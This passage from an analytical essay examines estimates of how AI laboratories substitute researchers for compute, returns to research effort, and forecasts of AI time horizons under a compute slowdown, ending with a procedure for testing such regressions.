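
The only new variable is training compute. As long as x is constant, it is part of the intercept, so the regression doesn't require its value. Including training compute lowers the coefficient on relative prices from 2.58 to −0.10. This coefficient estimates the elasticity of substitution, which can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is well within sampling error of zero. At zero, researchers and frontier experiments are perfect complements, so adding researchers without adding experiments doesn't increase research output.

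The same history can support both results. For example, over several years at a hypothetical laboratory, wages double, the price of compute falls to a quarter of its initial level, staff grow fivefold, and training and research compute each grow 1,000-fold.

| | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity per worker | Rises 200-fold | Falls 5-fold |
| Wage relative to the input's price | Rises 8-fold | Falls 125-fold |
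| Implied elasticity | ln 200 / ln 8 = 2.5 | ln 5 / ln 125 = 0.33 |

Operations became cheaper relative to staff, and the laboratory's use of them grew by far more than their relative price fell. Frontier experiments became much more expensive because each needs 1,000 times the compute, yet the laboratory reduced the number per worker only fivefold. The laboratory seems able to switch readily between inputs in the first column but not in the second.

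### Research compute as a third of training compute

No company publishes a time series of its research compute. Whitfill and Wu estimate it from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They apply that ratio to every company and year, taking one third of the total training compute that Epoch AI estimates for the company's models that year. When a company released no major model in a year, they repeat the previous year's figure.

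With K equal to T/3, the outcome in both regressions is

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \ln T - \ln 3 - \ln L$$

In the frontier-experiment regression, ln T is therefore on both sides. Subtracting it from both sides changes its own coefficient and leaves the coefficient on relative prices exactly as it was. One would get the same −0.10 from

$$-\ln L = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + b\ln T$$

where b is a free coefficient. Research compute has disappeared, and only headcount identifies the elasticity. The result means that, within a company and at a given level of training compute, a 10 per cent higher wage relative to the price of compute went with about 1 per cent more staff. That is a fact about hiring, and it becomes an elasticity of substitution only if the one-third rule is right.

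The rule also fixes the number of frontier experiments at x/3 a year, which assumes that no company ever changed it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this in a footnote, warning that both estimates could be wrong if the ratio has changed a lot, and that the frontier-experiment estimate "could be badly wrong". That regression's R² of 0.98 doesn't make the estimate more credible, because the outcome contains one of the inputs.

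Their argument for doubting the raw-compute version has a related weakness. They reason that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute as a control should not change the coefficient on prices. But any error in recorded training compute affects both the outcome and the control, so the control can absorb part of the price effect even if the raw-compute version is correct.

There is also evidence against the assumed ratio of one third. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments took the other 90 per cent. The ratio of experiment to training compute would then be nine to one, 27 times the ratio assumed for the same company and year. The two sources probably classify compute differently,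 since a large trial run can count as either training or research.

The slope is affected only if the ratio changed. If the ratio tripled over the invented laboratory's history, the raw-compute elasticity would be 3.1 and the frontier-experiment elasticity 0.11. If it fell to a third of its starting value, the elasticities would be 2.0 and 0.56. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite for Chinese companies and for an open research model are similar to OpenAI's, but they cover recent models, so they cannot show what the ratio was in 2016.

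### Checks on the two elasticities

The contrast between the two specifications survives most of Whitfill and Wu's checks:

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

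The team uses local pay for skilled workers as an instrument to deal with a confounder. If researchers become better at using compute, their wages and their compute per head may both rise, although neither causes the other. Local pay affects the wages a laboratory must offer but presumably not how its research works, so the team uses only the part of the price variation that local pay predicts. The instrument is strong in the raw-compute regression and borderline in the other. None of the checks varies the one-third rule over time.

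The last row is the important exception, because the raw-compute elasticity fell to 0.89 when the team changed how it calculated compute prices. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 indicates complements. The estimate is only about one standard error below 1.

Adjusting for algorithmic efficiency can produce a drop of this kind, because better algorithms make the price of *effective* research compute fall faster than the price of an operation. Suppose the invented laboratory's algorithms became 100 times as efficient. If we adjust only the price, wages rise 800-fold relative to compute instead of 8-fold, and the elasticity falls from 2.5 to 0.8. But effective compute per worker has also risen by a further factor of 100, and adjusting both gives an elasticity of 1.5. Adjusting prices alone can therefore make workers and compute look like complements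 rather than substitutes, even though the laboratory did nothing differently.

### Returns to research effort

Another line of work asks how much algorithmic progress a given increase in research effort buys. Write R for research effort, the value of F. Dividing the production function for ideas by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic quality, g_A = θA^(φ−1)R^λ. If that rate is steady, the drag from harder ideas has to cancel the growth of effort, so (1 − φ)g_A = λg_R, and

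$$\text{return to research} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

A return of 1 means that each doubling of effort goes with one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. If AI systems did all the research and compute did not limit progress, it would accelerate by itself at any return above 1.

The measured growth of research effort depends on what counts as an input. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of the number of researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI systems doing research, weighting each by its share of spending. As before, these weights are justified if the laboratory minimises its costs, because 1 per cent more of an input then raises research effort by 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of the budget.

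*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several growth rates for research inputs. The table divides Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency progress, 0.92 a year in natural logarithms (about 2.5-fold), by each of these rates. The last row also assumes that operations per dollar grow 1.4-fold a year.

| Research input | Growth per year, in logarithms | Return |
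|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
| Staff of frontier laboratories | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Staff (one third) and spending on compute (two thirds) | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Staff (one third) and quantity of compute (two thirds) | 1.38 | 0.67 |

Research compute has grown faster than staff, so counting it as an input lowers the estimated return to research effort. Measuring compute in operations instead of dollars lowers the estimate further, because each dollar buys more operations every year. The 4.4 figure is the least comparable because it compares progress that came largely from leading laboratories with hiring across the whole sector.

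Tadepalli uses staff alone in his main calculation. His model covers AI systems that replace researchers and omits experimental compute, so he treats 1.15 only as the upper end of a range. In his simulations, progress becomes self-sustaining in 49 per cent of draws, which he says should not be read as a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the variance in that outcome, and uncertainty about input growth accounts for 11 per cent. The share for input growth would be larger if the range for inputs covered every value in the table.

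Cunningham and colleagues put the return at 1. They assume that staff, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency all grow about threefold a year, so the unknown budget shares don't affect the result. They leave out the compute that runs AI research assistants because it was small when the efficiency estimate was made. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Even at 5 per cent of the budget, an input growing that fast would reduce the calculated return to about 0.7. The formula assumes steady growth, however, and would no longer apply because growth would hardly be steady by then.

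Another weakness of Tadepalli's ratio is that its two growth rates cover different periods. The staff growth is mostly from late 2022 onwards, while his main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. Research also takes place before the resulting improvement appears in a model, so when labs are hiring rapidly, today's gains reflect the growth rate of research effort at an earlier time.

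### Deflating a research budget

If a laboratory published only its total research budget, one could still calculate the growth of its research effort as the growth of spending minus the growth of input prices. National statisticians do this for other industries with a *deflator*, an index of the industry's input prices. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing deflator fits AI research, because compute prices fall quickly while wages do not.

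Suppose a laboratory's budget triples in a year, with two thirds spent on compute and one third on staff. Suppose also that operations per dollar grow 1.4-fold and wages rise 5 per cent. Average input prices then fall by about 19 per cent, and research effort grows 3.7-fold. Deflating the budget by general inflation of 3 per cent would give only 2.9-fold growth. If staff took two thirds of the budget instead, research effort would grow 3.2-fold, so two laboratories with identical budgets need different deflators if they divide their spending differently.

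The budget shares also change over time, and the direction depends on the disputed elasticity. If compute and staff are substitutes, laboratories spend a larger share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, and the index has to give falling compute prices more weight each year. If they are complements, compute's share shrinks as it gets cheaper. An outsider would need yearly shares for each laboratory, so Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to construct their own deflator and publish it with their total research spending.

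### The data and experiments that would help

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on substitution between researchers and compute inconclusive. Apart from data quality, they consider it unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with the size of training runs, which is the assumption on which the two regressions differ.

Better records would help with some of these measurement problems. The paper asks laboratories to report staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior from junior staff, experimental compute by research area and year, and the compute used to run AI systems on research tasks. It found almost no public data on the last of these. A yearly series for experimental compute would replace the one-third rule, and the frontier-experiment regression could then use actual changes in the number of experiments.

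Records of past choices would still not separate the effect of prices from the effects of other changes. The cleanest way to do so is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this is expensive and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour.

An even easier method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Suppose a manager expects doubling both to double progress, and considers the two inputs equally important. If the inputs are perfect complements, doubling only one does not increase progress. If their elasticity of substitution is 1, doubling either one multiplies progress by 1.41, and the two gains multiply to 2. If they are perfect substitutes, doubling either one multiplies progress by 1.5.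 The answers would be opinions, but the calculation does not require wages, prices or an assumed spending ratio.

### Whether compute limits software-driven acceleration

The elasticity attracts much attention because of a scenario in which AI systems do the work of researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases 100-fold, starting from equal weights on labour and compute.

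| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | Unlimited |
| 1 | 10 times | Unlimited |
| 0.89 | 7 times | 325 times |
| 0 | No increase | No increase |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that lasting acceleration would then require φ to be above 1, so that ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. They think this is implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then also have produced an explosion. An elasticity of 0.89 would eventually stop the acceleration, but it hardly differs in effect from an elasticity of 1 for increases in labour of up to a hundredfold. In practice, whether the elasticity is near 0 or near 1 therefore matters more than whether it is above or below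 1.

Those who expect compute to limit progress argue that researchers eventually have to test their ideas at scale. Cunningham and colleagues add that algorithmic gains have depended on training runs getting larger, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. If training compute stayed fixed, a laboratory might discover methods it lacked the compute to benefit from. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an experiment in which METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while returns to spending on human labour declined much more slowly.

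The opposing argument is that more or better researchers can reduce the need for compute by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. In the frontier-experiment model, this would be a rise in x. The regression assumes that x is constant, so it cannot detect such a rise. The dependence on scale may itself be a result of plentiful compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories developed methods for large runs because they had enough compute for them, and that under a long-term limit on compute they might look for methods that suit small runs.

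A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues finds no self-sustaining acceleration yet. It multiplies three quantities: the return to research, the increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined benchmark score), and the response of capability to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5. Acceleration sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1, so with a return of 1, each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with Claude, after a rise of 16 points on the index since early 2025. That is about 9 per cent a point if the report is taken at face value, which Cunningham and colleagues consider too generous. They expect the figure to increase.

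The 15 per cent threshold depends on how one measures research inputs. If research effort includes staff and spending on compute, the return is 0.80 and the threshold rises to 19 per cent. If the return is instead calculated by dividing by the growth of research staff across the whole sector, it is 4.4 and the threshold falls to 3.5 per cent, so the same 9 per cent would count as self-sustaining acceleration.

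## Testing a forecast against other input measures

Compute, spending, training data and calendar time have all risen together, so regressions on different inputs can fit past capability equally well. Their forecasts diverge once one input slows down and the others don't.

Suppose again that capability is y = k ln C + m t, and that ln C has grown by a steady g a year. Capability then rises by kg + m a year. The data determine only this sum, so a higher k with a lower m can fit equally well. If compute growth changes to g′, the forecast becomes kg′ + m a year, which depends on how the original sum divides between compute and time.

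The extreme case is a regression on a single input. Suppose that each year frontier capability rises 0.55 units, the rate found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, while compute grows 5-fold and operations per dollar grow 1.4-fold. Spending then grows 3.6-fold. Suppose also that the number of training tokens grows as the square root of compute, or 2.2-fold. If capability and the logarithms of the inputs all rise in straight lines, a regression on any one of the inputs fits the past perfectly. The table shows the yearly gain in capability that each regression would predict if budgets stopped growing, or if the number of tokens did.

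| Only input in the regression | Forecast if budgets stop growing | Forecast if tokens stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Compute | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Spending | 0 | 0.55 |
| Training tokens | 0.11 | 0 |

In the first scenario, chips still get cheaper, so compute grows 1.4-fold a year and tokens grow as the square root of compute. In the second, developers keep spending and put all the extra compute into larger models. Few forecasters would rely on one input alone, but a regression with several inputs has a milder form of the same problem, because it can't reliably separate the effects of inputs that always moved together.

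### Compute growth falling from 5-fold to 2-fold

The next example uses both compute and time. It assumes that

- frontier capability has risen 0.55 units a year while training compute grew 5-fold a year;
- capability is linear in log compute, with the same k at every scale and date;
- everything else that raised capability counts as algorithmic progress, which added a constant amount each year;
- compute growth falls to 2-fold a year and stays there, and the models released that year already reflect the change.

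The values of k are the 0.12 and 0.20 from individual model families and the three-family average of 0.168. Compute contributed k ln 5 a year before the slowdown and contributes k ln 2 afterwards. If algorithmic progress continues unchanged, capability growth becomes

$$0.55 - k(\ln 5 - \ln 2) = 0.55 - 0.916\,k$$

| k | Yearly gain from compute before | Yearly gain from algorithms before | Total after, algorithms unaffected | Total after, algorithms slow in proportion |
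|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 0.168 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The last column assumes that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, perhaps because researchers need compute for their experiments. Both parts of the total then shrink to 43 per cent (ln 2/ln 5) of their former size, so the total is 0.24 for any value of k.

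The forecast here depends more on the assumption about algorithms than on the estimate of k. Going from the lowest k to the highest changes the forecast by 0.07, while assuming that algorithmic progress depends on compute growth lowers the central forecast by 0.16. If only half of algorithmic progress depends on compute growth, the central forecast is 0.32.

Under the Rosetta Stone paper's conversion from capability to time horizon, the horizon doubles about every 4 months if capability grows by 0.55 units a year, every 6 months at 0.40 units, and every 9 or 10 months at 0.24.

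### A model that links algorithms to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the proportional case from a model of research. They write the 50 per cent time horizon Y as a function of effective training compute, and let algorithmic quality A improve through experiments:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

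Here C is training compute and E is experimental compute. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at the return to research, λ/β, times the growth rate of E. Let γ be the percentage increase in the horizon from 1 per cent more effective compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a laboratory's research and development compute, then

$$\text{growth of } Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth of research and development compute}$$

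Halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute therefore halves that of the horizon. This relation can be used as a forecast only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ has been constant from the steady growth of both the horizon and OpenAI's compute up to 2025.

One check used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which compute varies and the algorithms stay much the same. The horizons of the Llama models were measured directly, though less carefully than in METR's usual work, and horizons were also estimated from benchmark scores. With a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope for all 30 data points explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation. The lines flattened slightly at the top, perhaps partly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, which left the largest one short of data. Adjusting for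 this raised the share explained to 95 per cent.

The resulting γ is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The Rosetta Stone formula converts this to a k of about 0.12, which matches that paper's estimate for Llama 3.1. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two estimates share a model family.

This check tests only γ, not the link between compute and algorithmic progress, because the algorithms don't change within a family. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models with a constant γ would fit just as well. They calculate that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If that rate continued regardless of compute, a fall in compute growth from 5-fold to 2-fold would reduce the horizon's growth rate to 68 per cent of its former value. With the link, the growth rate would fall to 43 per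 cent of that value.

### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projection up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving as fast as they had since 2018, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On these assumptions, compute roughly follows its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

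At 50 per cent reliability, AI systems reach a one-week horizon about two years later than they would if the old trend continued, and a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, they reach a one-month horizon seven years later than on the old trend.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to be made during the slowdown. If growth drops to 43 per cent of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away when the slowdown began arrives 1.3 years late, and one that was three years away arrives four years late. If algorithmic progress were unaffected, growth would drop only to 68 per cent and the three-year milestone would be 1.4 years late, so most of the four-year delay comes from the assumption that algorithmic progress slows too.

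Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of the main model because, they argue, compute may be the tighter constraint. They point out that this omission rules out an acceleration driven by software alone. When they add human researchers, whose number grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

With that version's weights, if compute growth fell from 5-fold to 2-fold a year, effective research labour would have to grow about 11-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to avoid a slowdown. Hiring could not achieve this, but AI systems that do research might. The calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. If the two are strong complements, even that much labour would not be enough.

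They also let γ fall as compute grows. The resulting curve fits the two families only slightly better than a straight line, but it increases the delay to the one-week horizon from two years to seven.

The delays are probably too long because the model applies the new rate of algorithmic progress immediately, although A takes time to adjust. If λ is 1, the remaining gap to the new rate halves about every 5 months when compute grows 5-fold a year, but only about once a year when it grows 2-fold. Algorithms would therefore improve faster during the first year or two of the slowdown than the forecast assumes.

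### How later data bear on the forecast

Later data have weakened the premise of steady growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more long tasks, still shows the time horizon doubling every 196 days over the full series from 2019. But the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

If horizon growth is always proportional to compute growth, a fall in the horizon's doubling time from 196 to 89 days requires compute's doubling time to shrink by the same factor of 2.2. Compute growth would have to rise, for example, from 4-fold to 21-fold a year. That doesn't seem to have happened. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold in both 2024 and 2025, close to the long-run trend of 4- to 5-fold a year for training runs. These figures include compute for serving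 customers, so research compute may have grown somewhat faster, but it is very unlikely to have grown 21-fold a year.

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in tasks. When METR moved from its old task suite to the new one, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because estimates for GPT-4 went down and those for recent models went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

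The acceleration could also be temporary. A forum post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, suggests that it came from developers rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. The boost would end once reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training, having moved the older trend forward by less than a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* similarly predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If these predictions are right, the long-run ratio in the paper could still hold. If the gain instead came from a better method that did not depend on compute growth, the model omits a source of progress.

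The choice of base period matters as much as the slowdown. Suppose compute growth falls from 4-fold to 2-fold, halving its logarithmic growth rate. The doubling time then rises from 89 to 178 days if the forecast starts from the trend since 2024, and from 196 to 392 days if it starts from the full series. The 178 days is still slightly shorter than the full series' 196 days before any slowdown.

OpenAI has also revised its spending plans several times. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* describes an early 2026 projection of $665 billion for training and running models up to 2030. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company gave investors a figure of about $600 billion in February, while a July presentation gave $856 billion for compute and infrastructure. Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion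 as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* gives about $750 billion. The totals may cover different things, and they include the cost of serving customers, which the paper's model leaves out.

A larger total doesn't necessarily shorten the delays, because the forecast depends on how fast compute grows. If spending were 43 per cent higher in every year (the gap between $600 billion and $856 billion), its growth rate would not change. The horizon would get a one-time boost worth three or four months of growth at the old pace. Determining whether the timing of the slowdown has changed would require the new plan's annual spending on research and training.

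The slowdown hasn't begun, so nobody has been able to test the forecast directly. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to grow about 4-fold again in 2026, but it also explains why growth might slow later. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 per cent and their compute grew 4-fold a year while the world total grew 3-fold, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Their compute could then grow little faster than chip production.

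### A procedure for testing a result

A researcher should first state the causal question, including what stays fixed. "What if only the final training runs grew more slowly?" and "What if all of a laboratory's compute did?" have different answers. In the example, they are 0.40 and 0.24, respectively, if algorithmic progress depends fully on compute. A regression that controls for algorithmic quality can be used to answer only the first question, because the control removes any gain that compute produces through research.

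The researcher then lists every defensible measure of each input and of capability, preferably before seeing any results. Compute inferred from benchmark scores, for instance, doesn't belong on the list when those scores are the outcome, because the regression would be circular. Three measures of compute, two of data, three capability scores and two ways of controlling for time make 36 regressions. If the slope changes sign or size across them, the conclusion depends on measurement. Finding 30 positive slopes out of 36 doesn't make a positive effect 83 per cent likely, because all 36 regressions use much the same models and share many of the same errors.

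METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) applies this kind of test to the 50 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours under the standard method. The estimate varied by a factor of about 1.5 across other ways of fitting the success curve. It fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR used only tasks it has not published, almost entirely because this excluded a few public tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

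The next step is to simulate errors in the inputs. METR did this with a method called SIMEX, which adds more random error to data that already contain some, measures how the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to no error. If existing error has reduced a compute slope to 80 per cent of its true value, the attenuation formula implies that adding the same amount of error again would reduce it to 67 per cent, a further loss of a sixth. Assuming that the original error also removed a sixth gives a corrected slope of 96 per cent of the true value.

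The method requires knowing how large the errors are. METR could estimate the errors in task lengths because several people had attempted some of the same tasks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives medians with 90 per cent intervals for laboratories' compute. The correction is still rough. It lowered the Opus 4.6 horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but individual simulations with extra error ranged from no change to a 150 per cent increase.

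Combining the tests can reveal more than running each one separately. With both the error correction and the unpublished tasks, the standard method gave 5 hours 20 minutes, lower than with either change alone. The correction also reduced the disagreement between different curves, so some of that disagreement came from how each curve responds to noise.

Random error is the easiest kind to simulate. Many of the worst errors in compute figures, such as those from counting all the parameters of mixture-of-experts models, affect a whole group of models in the same direction. A researcher has to simulate these separately, by changing the figures for all the affected models at once.

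Dropping one developer or model family at a time shows whether the result depends on a single group. In the worked example, leaving out each of the three families in turn changes the average k and gives forecasts of 0.38, 0.40 and 0.41. The forecasts differ little, but all three families are Meta's, so the test can't detect effects specific to Meta.

The researcher should also fit the regression without the largest models and then predict them, to test whether the slope continues at greater scale. Doing the same with the newest models tests whether the trend continues over time. Rosetta Stone extrapolated from data up to September 2024, a starting date deliberately chosen as the least favourable, and its forecast for the following year was slightly too low. All the models that advanced the frontier after that date were reasoning models.

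The newest models are often also the largest, so a bad prediction for them could be due to either scale or time. Models are more informative when scale and release date don't increase together. GPT-5 is one of the few such models at the frontier, since it probably used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. For time horizons, holding out new models will also become less useful unless the tests improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded task suite as nearly saturated, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says some releases may never be measured.

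| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refit with every combination of measures | Dependence on how someone measured the inputs or outcome | An error common to all the measures |
| Simulate input error | Slopes flattened by random error | Errors of a kind or size nobody thought to simulate |
| Drop one developer or family | Dependence on one group | A peculiarity that all the groups share |
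| Hold out the largest models | A slope that changes within the observed range | A change at larger scales |
| Hold out the newest models | A past change in trend | The next change |

Finally, the researcher should report the full range of results. For the slowdown example, this includes the uncertainty in past growth, which the Rosetta Stone paper puts at 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. Combining that range with the three values of k and both assumptions about algorithms gives a forecast of 0.19 to 0.56 units a year. The horizon would double every 12 months at the low end and every 4 months at the high end. Reporting only the central 0.40 would hide that the results range from a severe slowdown to almost none.

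### What no test can detect

None of these tests can detect a confounder that nobody has recorded. If laboratories with more compute also have better engineering, which no dataset measures, all 36 regressions could agree and still be wrong by about the same amount. Removing any one developer would not change the slope much. Predictions for held-out models could still be accurate, as long as engineering and compute kept rising together.

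König and colleagues warn that combining research designs may not help, because a study that fills gaps in observational data with a substitute measure has the weaknesses of both. They recommend running different designs in parallel and checking whether the results agree.

A researcher can calculate how strong a confounder would have to be. For example, to explain the gap between an estimated k of 0.168 and a true value of 0.12, the confounder would have to add about 0.11 units of capability for every tenfold increase in compute. Readers who know the laboratories can then judge whether better engineering could plausibly add that much.

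The link between compute and algorithmic progress is just as hard to test with existing data, because research compute has grown and algorithms have improved throughout the period on record. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised experiment on research teams, which could provide evidence before any slowdown.
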